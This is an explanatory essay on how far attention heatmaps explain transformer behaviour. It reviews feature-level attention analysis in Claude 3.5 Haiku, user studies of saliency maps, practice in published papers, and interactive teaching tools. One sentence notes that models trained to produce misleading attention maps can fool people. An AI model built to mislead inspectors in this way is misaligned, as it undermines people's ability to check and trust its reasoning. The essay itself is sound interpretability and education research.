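For most heads in large models, nobody has explained the attention pattern as fully as for induction heads. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, takes the patterns as given by fixing the attention weights at the values they had for the prompt being studied. It replaces the feed-forward layers with a more interpretable network and describes the model's internal vectors as combinations of features, which are patterns of activity that people can often label, such as "first name". It then graphs how the features influence one another and the answer.

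Later that year, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained why this is a problem. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it continued with "Sally". The original kind of graph has a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer. This link shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", which a heatmap could have shown.

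Their new method explains the attention score, the number that goes into softmax. The score is a product of the vectors at two positions, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Leaving out bias and error terms, it is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} q_i\, k_j \left(u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\right)$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the features at the query and key positions, $q_i$ and $k_j$ are their strengths, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. For instance, a score of 4 might be the sum of 3 from pairs involving the feature "name of an aunt or uncle", 2 from pairs involving names in general, and −1 from everything else.

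For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the heads attended to the right option because its tokens had a "correct answer" feature. The researchers tested this explanation by weakening the feature at the right option and adding it to a wrong one.

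Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow. They expected it to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this. One group of heads attended from the color to "banana" when the color matched the fruit, and another group did so when it didn't. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries, attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is much better evidence than a heatmap alone because they changed a cause of the attention pattern, and both the pattern and the answer changed as a result.

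The method explains individual scores, but a token can also get a large weight because all the other scores are low. The researchers can see those other scores but still have to look for important ones by hand. They had to alter about 3% to 10% of the heads to change the "Sally" answer, probably because later heads compensated for the altered ones. When they froze the remaining heads' attention, they needed fewer than half as many changes. If later heads do compensate in this way, removing one head could make it seem less important than it is.

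One head may also be too small a unit to study. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained networks to imitate attention layers using features that could move through several heads at once. When each feature was restricted to one head, the networks usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The researchers present these results as preliminary, but if the results hold, some of what attention does will not be visible in any single head's map.

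### How good the guesses from heatmaps are

Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention maps are useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervention. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how well this works. The researchers built a tool for browsing a head's attention maps across many texts, and studied four kinds of head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

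The easiest case was an induction head that responds to rhyme. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It looked like an ordinary induction head, except that "gleam" hadn't occurred earlier. Breaking the attention score into features showed that the head matched the "ee" sound and then copied the line break as usual.

Luger and colleagues had previously studied an early-layer head for its role in tracking the width of lines. They found that it also joins the pieces of long words and of years, which the model splits into tokens such as "1" and "776". All three functions were visible in the maps if someone looked at enough different texts. From the maps, the head appeared to join the pieces of every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tested the years one by one, it attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the maps nor the features had shown.

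Another head attended between place names in a way that was hard to interpret. In a few invented sentences, it seemed to attend to the odd one out. In 185 sentences listing five cities as belonging to one country, with one city from elsewhere, its attention from the country's name was strongest to the foreign city 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In one passage, for example, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

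The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had put information about Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Most people would dismiss that line as noise, since the words alone don't suggest this explanation, and Luger and colleagues still don't claim to understand the head fully.

These tests change the text or examine the features to see how the head's attention responds. They don't measure how much the model's answers depend on the head. That would still require removing the head or patching its output.

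*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the heads whose attention best matches known links between genes matter to the predictions of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity. Researchers ranked the model's 324 heads by this match, then gave the top heads equal attention weights everywhere. This did not change the model's score for predicting the results of altering genes, which stayed at about 0.70 (0.5 is chance). But removing the feed-forward output of three layers also left the score at 0.70, so the test may not be sensitive enough to show that the heads are unimportant.

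Heatmaps have therefore been a good source of guesses about simple heads, especially in early layers, but a less reliable one for heads in the middle of a model. These case studies can't show how often such guesses are right, because researchers choose heads that look promising. Luger and colleagues, for example, picked the head with three jobs partly because the jobs were easy to tell apart.

The line from "it" to "animal" is a reasonable guess by the same standard. To test it, researchers would need to use many pairs of sentences like the ones ending in "tired" and "wide", and patch randomly chosen heads from the same layer as well as the head whose attention the line shows. If patching the random heads changed the choice between "il" and "elle" just as often, the line would be a poor guide to how the model chooses the pronoun.

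## How people and published papers interpret attention maps

Researchers with access to a model can remove or patch an attention head to test an interpretation of its heatmap. Most people who see an attention map can't do this and have to judge from the map whether to trust the model's output. Several teams have measured how well people make this judgment, usually by showing them maps and asking them to predict what the model will get right.

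### Guessing whether an answer is right

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) covers visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about photographs. In one example, the model was shown a dump truck and asked "What kind of truck is this?" It answered "pickup", although the attention map correctly highlighted the truck.

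These maps came from the attention weights of a transformer with four layers of 12 heads each. Its input had 115 tokens, 49 of which were patches of the photograph. To get a single picture, the researchers took the last layer's weights on the patches and averaged them over all 12 heads and all 115 tokens attending to the patches. Each map is therefore an average of 1,380 rows of weights, which could easily hide a clear pattern in one head.

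One group of people saw only the photograph and the question, while another also saw the map. Both groups guessed whether the model would answer correctly and earned a bonus for accuracy. Five people judged each question, giving 3,300 judgements without maps and 3,000 with them. Two more groups saw improved maps and a second picture, the "error map". The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

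| What people saw | All questions | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.2 | 64.0 | 49.3 |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Map from one selected head, with error map | 60.0 | 59.5 | 60.4 |
| Map trained to resemble human attention, with error map | 60.1 | 65.2 | 55.1 |

The ordinary attention maps did not help. To find out why, Ray and colleagues used records of where people had looked in the photographs to answer the same questions. They called a map relevant if it ranked the patches in a similar order to the human record. Viewers more often expected a correct answer when the map was relevant, but the average rank correlation with the human record was nearly the same whether the model was right (0.32) or wrong (0.31).

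A viewer can learn little about whether a model's answer is right from a map that covers the relevant region if the maps for wrong answers cover it almost as often. Suppose a model is right half the time, and its maps cover the relevant region for 80% of its right answers and 79% of its wrong ones. When a map covers the region, the probability that the answer is right is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.79), or 50.3%, compared with 50% before the viewer saw the map.

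The map of the dump truck may still have accurately shown which parts of the photograph the model used. A model can use the right part of a photograph and still misidentify what is there, and a map of locations can't reveal that mistake. The study therefore shows that these maps are little use for spotting wrong answers, but it doesn't show that they are inaccurate about what the model used.

Making the maps look more human didn't solve the problem. When Ray and colleagues trained a small network to produce maps like the human records, the average correlation rose to 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, so the maps look convincing in both cases. The head whose maps best separated right answers from wrong ones had correlations of only 0.35 and 0.31, but its maps scored better on the researchers' own statistical measure of helpfulness.

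The error map highlights the regions that led a separate network to predict that the model would fail. According to the paper's summary, the new maps improve people's understanding by 30%, but overall accuracy rose by only about 3 percentage points. With the selected head and the error map, people recognized more wrong answers but also doubted more right ones, so some of the change may be greater suspicion. No group saw the improved attention maps without error maps, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

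Ray and colleagues also tried a fake map, a soft-edged spot in the middle of every photograph. It scored 2.35 on their measure of helpfulness, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary attention maps. The fake map contains no information about the model's calculation, but it scores well because the model is right more often when the relevant object is near the center. In this respect it resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's invented highlighting system. Ray and colleagues state that they were studying helpfulness, not faithfulness.

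### Saliency maps under the name of attention

Akula and Zhu (2022) present *Attention cannot be an Explanation* as a follow-up to Jain and Wallace, and its title sounds like a verdict on the 2019 dispute. But their main experiment used VGG-16, an image classifier without attention weights. They use "attention based explanations" to mean maps from five other methods: CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP and SmoothGrad.

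All five methods produce saliency maps. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients, while LRP traces the prediction backward through the network and gives each pixel a share of it. Bastings and Filippova recommended this kind of importance score instead of attention weights. The study's negative result, if it counts against any method, therefore counts against saliency maps.

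Akula and Zhu recruited 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool, none with a background in computer vision, and randomly divided them into nine groups of about 20. Five groups saw saliency maps, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw no explanation. Everyone first looked at photographs of birds with the model's predictions, then judged which images the model would classify correctly.

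The researchers measured two kinds of "justified trust". Positive trust is the share of the model's correct predictions that a person expected to be correct, and negative trust is the share of its incorrect predictions that the person expected to be incorrect. Someone who always believes the model would score 100% on positive trust and 0% on negative trust. Reliance is proportional to the sum of the two. Despite their names, these scores measure how well people predict whether the model is correct, not how much they like it.

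None of the saliency maps led to significantly more trust or reliance than giving no explanation. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. That is a serious gap because, with about 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People also rated the maps poorly, scoring their usefulness between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

Two of the other kinds of explanation did significantly better than the maps on trust and reliance. One shows how much a concept, such as stripes, mattered for a class, such as "zebra". The other describes what changes to the image would change the model's output. Both received usefulness ratings above 7.

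In another test, people saw the predictions of three networks of different quality and rated how reliable each one was. Saliency maps again helped no more than giving no explanation. Akula and Zhu also report that reliance grew more slowly over several sessions with saliency maps than without explanations, but that experiment had only eight participants, too few to compare so many methods.

A much larger study, *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result. It recruited 455 people online and showed each of them 16 image classifications with heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME. Participants judged whether each prediction was correct. They were right 51.4% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, but their average confidence was 73%.

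People accepted about 70% of the right predictions and about 67% of the wrong ones, assuming "correct" counts as the positive answer, as is usual. The heatmaps therefore seem to have barely helped people tell the two apart. But Labarta and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so their study can't show whether the maps caused the high confidence. Some people may also have clicked through the survey without much thought.

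*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) reviews several years of work at Oregon State University. Li writes that simple heatmaps often increased people's trust but didn't improve their predictions of the network's output, and sometimes made those predictions worse. This is a good reason not to evaluate maps by asking people whether they trust the model more.

Attention maps from models trained to mislead, like those of Pruthi and colleagues, can fool people too.

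### One highlighted region or several

A single heatmap can mislead people because a classifier often has more than one way to recognize an object. In Li's example, a classifier remained confident that a photograph showed a school bus when it saw only a small part of the image, and also when that part was missing. A heatmap with one bright region suggests that the classifier needed that region, when it was only sufficient.

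*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) proposes a "structured attention graph" to deal with this. Like the maps of Akula and Zhu, it contains no attention weights. The method divides a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and searches for small sets of patches that keep the classifier's confidence at or above 90% of its original level. It picks three sets that overlap as little as possible, then shows how confidence falls as single patches are removed from each.

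Sixty engineering students took part in the main experiment, in three groups. For each of ten photographs, they saw two versions with different parts covered and chose the one they thought would get the higher confidence. They answered once without an explanation and again with either a graph or a single saliency map. With the graph, they got 8.6 out of 10 right on average. With the two kinds of saliency map, they got 5.4 and 5.3, while guessing would average 5.

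According to Li, accuracy averaged 57% without an explanation and 86% with the graph. Accuracy with single maps was slightly lower than with no explanation, but the difference was not significant. People were more confident about their right answers than their wrong ones when they used the graph, but about equally confident in both when they used single maps.

The improvement is large, but the test suited the graph. The graph shows the classifier's confidence for many partly covered versions of a photograph, and the questions asked about two more such versions. The study also used images with several explanations, where a single map is weakest. People could click on an option to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it, which brought them quite close to the answer. Li reports that this feature raised accuracy from 66% to 86%. Even without it, *One Explanation is Not Enough*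 found that people did significantly better with the graph than with single maps.

I draw a narrower conclusion than the graph's inventors do. People can predict what happens when parts of an image disappear if they have seen what happens when similar parts disappear. An attention map doesn't contain this information, so there is little reason to expect it to help with such predictions. Attention maps might still do better on other questions, but these experiments didn't test that.

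Heatmaps are more useful when someone tests what they suggest. Li describes a network that classified chest X-rays as showing COVID-19 or not. A detailed saliency map sometimes highlighted printed characters in the image instead of the lungs, which was a reason to suspect that the network relied on the characters. When the researchers blurred the chest but left a character visible, the network still gave the diagnosis, which showed that it could rely on them. Removing the characters from the data made such networks work better on new images.

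### How the drawing changes people's judgement

People's opinion of a map also depends on how it is drawn. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps fitted the objects in photographs. A third saw the maps as heatmaps, a third as contour lines, and a third as masks that either showed or hid each part of the image.

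For each photograph, people saw nine versions of the same map and chose the ones that captured the object well. The versions differed in settings such as the value at which the color scale reached its brightest shade. In one example, a person accepted six of the nine heatmaps of a polar bear, while someone who saw masks made from the same numbers accepted three.

Zhao and colleagues measured how well a map fitted an object by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover:

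$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S \cup G|}$$

Here $S$ is the highlighted region and $G$ is the object. If the region and the object each cover 10 squares and overlap on 5, the result is 5/15, or 0.33. When the fit was poor, the drawing style made little difference to approval. As the fit improved, approval rose almost twice as fast for heatmaps and contours as for masks. An increase of 0.5 in this measure was associated with about four more accepted versions for heatmaps and about two more for masks.

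This is probably because viewers can ignore the darker areas of a heatmap, whereas a mask presents everything it shows as equally important. People were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. Participants didn't have to predict what the model would do, so the experiment only shows what makes a map look right. Its warning also applies to attention maps, because the people who make them choose the color scale, the smoothing and sometimes which tokens to hide.

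### Attention maps in research papers

Researchers who publish attention maps often rely on the same kind of visual judgement. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews 55 papers on attention-based models, published between January 2020 and January 2024. Most of the models combine several kinds of input, such as images and text, or generate a sequence. Attention was the most common basis for the explanations in these papers. Because of its dates, the review covers practice in the years after the 2019 dispute, not current practice.

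Some papers didn't give enough detail for a reader to know what their maps showed. Kibria and colleagues mention a model by Meng and colleagues that predicts depression from health records. Meng's team used BertViz to draw attention from the last layer but didn't specify how they combined the heads. Feucht and colleagues highlighted the "top attention scores" in hospital discharge summaries without explaining how they calculated them. Zheng and colleagues also didn't say how they combined the heads in their study of drugs and their targets.

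The method used to combine attention heads can greatly change the map. If one head gives a word in a patient's record a weight of 0.9 and eleven others give it 0.01, the average is about 0.08, while a map of the largest weight from any head shows 0.9. A doctor would probably notice the word on the second map and overlook it on the first. Several other teams did state their method, usually averaging the heads of the last layer. This is at least clear, though the vectors in that layer also mix information from different words the most.

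Going by the review's list of evaluation methods, 37 of the 55 papers evaluated their explanations qualitatively, such as by checking whether a map seemed intuitive, agreed with expert knowledge or looked better than another map. Only three measured people's judgements quantitatively.

Kibria and colleagues count 18 papers that evaluated faithfulness, but they use the word more broadly than Jacovi and Goldberg do. Eight of the 18 used BLEU, a score for translations, and several of the explanations they evaluated were sentences rather than attention maps. If a model writes "the leaf has brown spots" to explain its diagnosis of a plant disease, a high BLEU score shows that a person wrote something similar, not that the model used the spots.

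In another of the 18, Treviso and colleagues tested attention weights and other methods on a system that estimates translation quality. They compared the highlighted words with those that people had marked as translation errors. Agreement would help an editor find mistakes, but it is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. A system might detect a mistranslated word from the words around it, and a faithful map would then highlight those words and score badly.

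A few papers in the review include tests that come closer to measuring faithfulness. Chefer and colleagues hid increasing amounts of the input, from 10% to 90%, and measured how accuracy changed, once starting with the parts ranked most important and once with those ranked least important. With a good ranking, accuracy should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. Comparing the two is better than hiding only the most important parts, because almost any model gets worse when enough of its input is missing. However, their method combined attention with gradients, so a good result wouldn't support using attention weights alone.

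In a study of how immune cells recognize fragments of proteins, Koyama and colleagues changed individual amino acids at positions of interest and checked how this affected the attention weights and the accuracy of the predictions. Unlike a picture of the original weights, this test can show whether the model depends on a highlighted position.

### Opposite uses of the 2019 dispute

Papers draw different lessons from the debate over attention. Akula and Zhu write that Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights are uncorrelated with gradients "and hence are not faithful". This claim is too strong, because the correlations varied a lot between models and gradients are not a sure guide to faithfulness either.

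Kibria and colleagues are more favorable to using attention weights as explanations. They acknowledge that this use is "debated", but add that the weights offer an intuitive way to observe a model's internal mechanics. This is reasonable if it means that people can see one step of the calculation. They also write that attention scores can show how much tokens influence each other with respect to the final prediction. That claim needs more evidence, because it concerns the whole network and not just one step.

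Elsewhere, Kibria and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that most explanations of this kind ignore the residual connections, and they describe how the field evaluates explanations as largely unsystematic.

Citing the dispute can't settle whether a new model's weights are informative, so researchers who want to use them need to test that model. A common test is to hide the inputs with the largest weights and report how much the error rises. Suppose a model forecasts electricity use from 20 variables, and hiding the three with the largest weights raises its squared error from 0.10 to 0.14. This suggests that the model uses at least one of the three, but to judge the attention weights, researchers also need comparisons with random and gradient-based choices, like those Serrano and Smith made.

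If hiding three random variables also raises the error to about 0.14, the weights identify important variables no better than chance. If hiding random variables usually raises it only to 0.11, but hiding the three with the highest gradient scores raises it to 0.20, the weights are informative but a poor choice of explanation. (These numbers are invented.) The method of hiding also matters, as it does when researchers remove attention heads, because setting the outdoor temperature to zero gives the model a freezing temperature as input instead of removing the information.

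Even a well-controlled test of this kind averages over many forecasts. It could support the claim that the model generally depends on the variables with large weights, but not the claim that yesterday's forecast was high because of the variable that was brightest on yesterday's map. To support the second claim, the researchers would have to change that variable's value for that day and run the model again.

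## What learners gain from interactive lessons on transformers

People may still learn how attention works from an attention map that is a poor guide to a model's prediction. Cho and colleagues tested whether beginners learn more about transformers from their browser tool, Transformer Explainer, than from a popular blog post or video. More than 563,000 people had used the tool by spring 2026, according to Georgia Tech's *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math than Human*.

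### How Transformer Explainer shows attention

Transformer Explainer runs the smallest version of GPT-2 on the user's computer. The user types some text and clicks a button, and an animation shows each token's vector moving through the model to a list of likely next tokens. The vectors travel along colored bands whose width matches the number of values in the vector, so the bands widen inside an MLP. The screen shows one layer and one head at a time. The other heads are stacked behind the current one, and users can page through them.

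Clicking on "Attention" opens the calculation. The bands for the queries and keys combine into a grid of dot products. A second grid shows the same numbers after scaling and masking, and a third shows the weights after softmax. Learners can compare the grids side by side and hover over a square to see its number. Another animation shows the weights multiplying the values. Learners see where the heatmap comes from and how the model uses it.

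Cho and colleagues show residual connections only as thin lines, which start to move when the user hovers over them. Machine learning instructors had warned them that more mathematical detail could overwhelm beginners. The instructors are probably right, but someone who overlooks the thin lines may think that a dark square means the model has lost the information about that word.

The first release showed only the first head of the first layer. Instructors said that the idea of many heads and layers remained abstract, so the team let users page through them.

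After these changes, 145 people tried both the tool and a blog post. Most (74%) preferred the tool, and they rated it higher on most usability questions. But some didn't know what to look at first, so Cho and colleagues added a guided tour of 20 short cards. This first study measured what people liked, which doesn't show how much they learned.

### The experiment with 90 beginners

For the main experiment, Cho and colleagues recruited people online who wanted to know how text-generating AI works but said they didn't understand it. They randomly assigned each person to one of three materials: Transformer Explainer, a post about GPT-2 from the blog that published *The Illustrated Transformer*, or 3Blue1Brown's videos on transformers. The researchers removed irrelevant parts so that each would take about 30 minutes. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes, then answered seven multiple-choice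 questions without looking back at the material.

The tool group got 73.3% of the questions right, or about five out of seven. The blog and video groups scored lower, and about the same as each other. If the materials taught equally well, a lead at least this large would appear about 2% of the time (p = 0.021 for each comparison).

These tests were one-sided, so they checked only whether the tool was better, not whether it was worse. A two-sided test would roughly double each p-value to 0.042, just under the usual limit of 0.05.

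The 90 people were those left from 128 after Cho and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a short check on the material, rushed through the quiz or studied for five minutes or less. These rules are sensible, but Cho and colleagues applied them after random assignment, and the check questions were different for each material. One question for the tool group, for example, was about the range of a slider. If that group's check removed more weak learners than the video group's did, the tool group would have had an advantage unrelated to teaching. Cho and colleagues don't report how many people they excluded from each group.

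Participants also took no test before the lesson. Random assignment makes a fair comparison possible without one, but nobody knows how many questions they could have answered beforehand. Almost a third had a background in computer science or information technology, so some may already have known a few of the answers.

The tool's lead varied a lot between topics. The table lists the six learning objectives, what users could do with each in the tool, and where Cho and colleagues report a lead. (Temperature is a setting that makes the choice of the next token more or less random.)

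| Topic | Interactive part of the tool | Lead on the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text one token at a time | Button that adds the next token | None reported |
| Overall architecture | Flow diagram, paging between layers | Over the video (p = 0.026) |
| Turning text into vectors | Expandable view of each token's vectors | None reported |
| Attention | Animated calculation, paging between heads | Marginal, over both (p = 0.056) |
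| MLP | None of its own | None reported |
| Output probabilities | Sliders for temperature and sampling | Over the blog (p = 0.011) |

The result for attention is therefore only suggestive. A two-sided p-value would be about 0.11, so a lead of this size could easily be due to chance. With 30 people in each group and two questions on the topic, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit.

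Learners scored comparatively low on the MLP, the only topic without its own interactive elements, and also rated their understanding of it comparatively low. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that interaction helps people learn. They may be right, but no lead is reported for two topics that did have interactive elements. The MLP question was also hard to answer well after any lesson, since it asked why a transformer needs such a layer after attention. Adding an interactive view of the MLP and repeating the quiz would test whether the lack of interaction explains the low scores.

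A learner who remembers a vivid animation of attention but very little about the MLP could easily and wrongly conclude that attention does all of a transformer's computation.

### Feeling that one has understood

The video group rated their understanding about as high as the tool group did but scored no better than the blog group. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can make people feel they have understood something they can't later recall. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5 but said they couldn't remember the details once the quiz began.

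The viewers may still have understood the video. Several complained that the material was hard to retain, and a quiz without notes tests memory as well as understanding. Letting them look back at the video while answering would help separate the two. Still, teachers should be careful about judging an attention animation by how clear people say it is, because people rated the video about as clear as the tool.

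Cho and colleagues also suggest that interaction may help learners judge their understanding more accurately, because they can change something and immediately see whether the result is what they expected. A later experiment gives this idea mixed support. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared Transformer Explainer with their own tool, which lets beginners do activation patching by dragging a cell from one grid to another. Each cell shows the words closest to the model's internal vector at that layer and position, a technique called the logit lens.

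Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 non-experts to one of two tools and gave them 13 questions afterwards. The researchers then converted participants' ratings of their own understanding to percentages and compared them with their scores.

| | Transformer Explainer | PatchLens |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29 | 32 |
| Correct answers out of 13 | 8.66 | 7.44 |
| Average rating of own understanding, out of 5 | 3.30 | 3.45 |
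| Converted rating compared with score | 10.5 points lower | 4.8 points higher |

Transformer Explainer's users underestimated themselves, while the video's viewers overestimated themselves. But PatchLens is also interactive, and its users rated themselves slightly higher than Transformer Explainer's users did while scoring slightly lower. Interaction alone doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. All of these differences are uncertain, since the gap in scores could plausibly be anywhere from 2.78 questions in Transformer Explainer's favor to 0.34 in PatchLens's favor.

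Excluding participants can also change the result substantially. Lincroft and colleagues excluded six people, most of them for changing their answers about their AI background until they qualified for the study. With those six included, Transformer Explainer's lead fell from 1.22 questions to 0.54. Cho and colleagues excluded a much larger share of their participants, nearly 30%, and did not report the result with everyone included.

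### What learners do with a live model

A live model, unlike a video, lets learners type their own text, which is supposed to be a major advantage. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, 26 of the 30 tool users named interactivity as one of the most helpful features, and many singled out entering their own words. But when Lincroft and colleagues recorded what people typed into Transformer Explainer, only one of the 29 users wrote a prompt from scratch. Fourteen extended one of the tool's examples, nearly all of them choosing the same sentence, and nine didn't run a prompt.

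With PatchLens, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt of their own. The difference from Transformer Explainer is large, but people had different reasons to type in each tool. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its lessons include ideas for new ones. Transformer Explainer opens with a finished example, so users can take the whole tour without changing it.

Learners who never change the example sentence can't discover, for instance, that the bright first column in GPT-2's attention maps has little to do with the first word. A guided tour that asked users to guess what replacing that word would do, and then to try it, would probably be more useful than another animation.

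Some beginners also have trouble with the heatmap itself. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues had 13 philosophy graduate students use a logit lens heatmap in a workshop, with layers along one axis and tokens along the other. Ten of the 13 said they were slightly familiar with heatmaps or not familiar at all. Participants had difficulty connecting the grid to the model, and several asked for a more direct picture. An attention heatmap has tokens along both axes and may be easier or harder to read, but a teacher still can't assume that people know how to read one.

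Technical vocabulary was another obstacle. In the later experiment, 45% of Transformer Explainer's users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 10% of PatchLens users, who more often had trouble operating the interface. In Cho and colleagues' study, participants rated Transformer Explainer only 3.07 out of 5 for how easily they could follow the explanations, though this was still the highest rating of the three materials.

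### TransforLearn

Three years earlier, Gao, Shao and colleagues had built *TransforLearn*, an interactive tutorial on transformers that translate text. Users type an English sentence, open any part of the model to see its calculation, and step through the translation one word at a time. The attention calculation and the MLP each have their own view.

The researchers first interviewed two lecturers, then surveyed 25 students who had already studied transformers. Students chose their difficulties from a list based on the interviews and could add others. They reported trouble with how the encoder and decoder connect and how the attention matrix is calculated. Twenty of the 25 were master's or doctoral students in computing or data science, so people with a good deal of training also find the calculation difficult. Students could report only difficulties they were aware of, however, so the survey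 would not have revealed wrong ideas about attention that they held confidently.

According to Lincroft and colleagues' summary, people who used TransforLearn answered most conceptual questions more accurately than readers of a blog tutorial, and were significantly faster on several. This agrees with Cho and colleagues' result for Transformer Explainer, although the two tools are quite different. Cho and colleagues criticize TransforLearn for showing each component in a separate view, which makes it hard to follow data from one to the next. If both tools teach better than a blog, the continuous flow in Transformer Explainer may not be essential. Nobody has compared the two directly, and TransforLearn is not available online.

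### Learning by training a small model

Interactive lessons don't always help. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compares interactive lessons on four AI topics with static versions and with no lesson. People improved on diversity, fairness and data representation, but their scores on language models fell. The interactive lesson on that topic let people blank out a word and see which words a model would put there. Lincroft and colleagues point out that scores on this topic also fell among people who had no lesson. The lesson is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, and the second test may have been harder.

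Pope and Tedre (2026) had more success with a different approach in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*. For homework, 162 students in a first-year computing course in Finland trained a tiny transformer in their browsers. They chose the texts, started the training and watched the output change from random characters to something like sentences. Before and after the exercise, they explained in their own words why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text.

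Mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10. Some students had thought that the model searches the web and fails to find the answer, or that it mistranslates English results into Finnish. Explanations based on the training data rose from 20 to 62. The course had not yet covered machine learning, so the change probably didn't come from a lecture.

But Pope and Tedre's study had no comparison group that skipped the activity. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, even people who had no lesson improved somewhat across all topics combined, possibly because answering the questions made them think. The questions may have had the same effect on Pope and Tedre's students, though that seems unlikely to explain such a large change.

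Students may also have picked up a new half-truth from the small model. Many wrote afterwards that wrong output comes from too little data or too short a training run. That is why a tiny model makes mistakes after a few minutes of training, but it is a much less likely reason for a mistake by a commercial chatbot, which was trained on an enormous amount of text. Learners seem to generalize readily from the model in front of them, and those who have seen one tidy attention head may well generalize from it too.

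These misconceptions were about what causes bad output. The students' model had attention heads, but Pope and Tedre didn't ask what the students thought the heads did.

### Testing whether learners take a weight for importance

None of these experiments tested learners on what a bright square means. Lincroft and colleagues' nine learning objectives do not include attention. Cho and colleagues' quiz has two questions about it: "In self-attention, what do Query, Key, and Value do?" and "Why use multiple heads in attention?" A learner could answer both correctly and still believe that the brightest square marks the word that determined the prediction.

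The usual answer to the first question may encourage this belief. In Cho and colleagues' analogy, the query identifies "which of the preceding tokens hold the most relevant information". One participant wanted to know whether some heads "agree on key words", which suggests that at least this person thought of attention as a way to pick out important words.

A short set of questions could detect the mistake. Suppose that a head reading "The animal was tired, so it" gives most of its weight at "it" to two earlier words. To keep the arithmetic simple, the values are single numbers and the other words contribute nothing. (All the numbers are invented.)

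| | "animal" | "tired" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value | 0.1 | 3 |

Every question has the same three options: "animal", "tired" and "can't tell from this".

1. The learner sees only the weights. Which word adds more to the head's output?
2. The learner now sees the values too. Which word adds more to the head's output?
3. Which word would change the model's next word more if someone deleted it?

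The right answer to the first question is "can't tell". Someone who picks "animal" has mistaken the weight for the contribution. The answer to the second is "tired", because 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 is larger than 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The second question also helps identify people who have only learned to distrust heatmaps and would answer "can't tell" to everything.

The answer to the third question is again "can't tell", because the prediction also depends on all the other heads, the MLPs and the residual connections. A learner who answers "tired" has understood the head but wrongly assumed that it alone determines the model's prediction. The questions need to appear one at a time, and learners must not be able to go back, because the second question reveals the answer to the first. Someone guessing at random would get all three right about 4% of the time.

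Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they tested learners immediately after the lesson and did not measure whether the learners remembered it later or could apply it to something new. Repeating these three questions a few weeks later, with a different sentence and different numbers, would test both. Also asking the questions before the lesson would show whether the lesson corrected the misreading or introduced it. Comparing these learners with a group that read the same explanation without a heatmap would show whether the heatmap was responsible.
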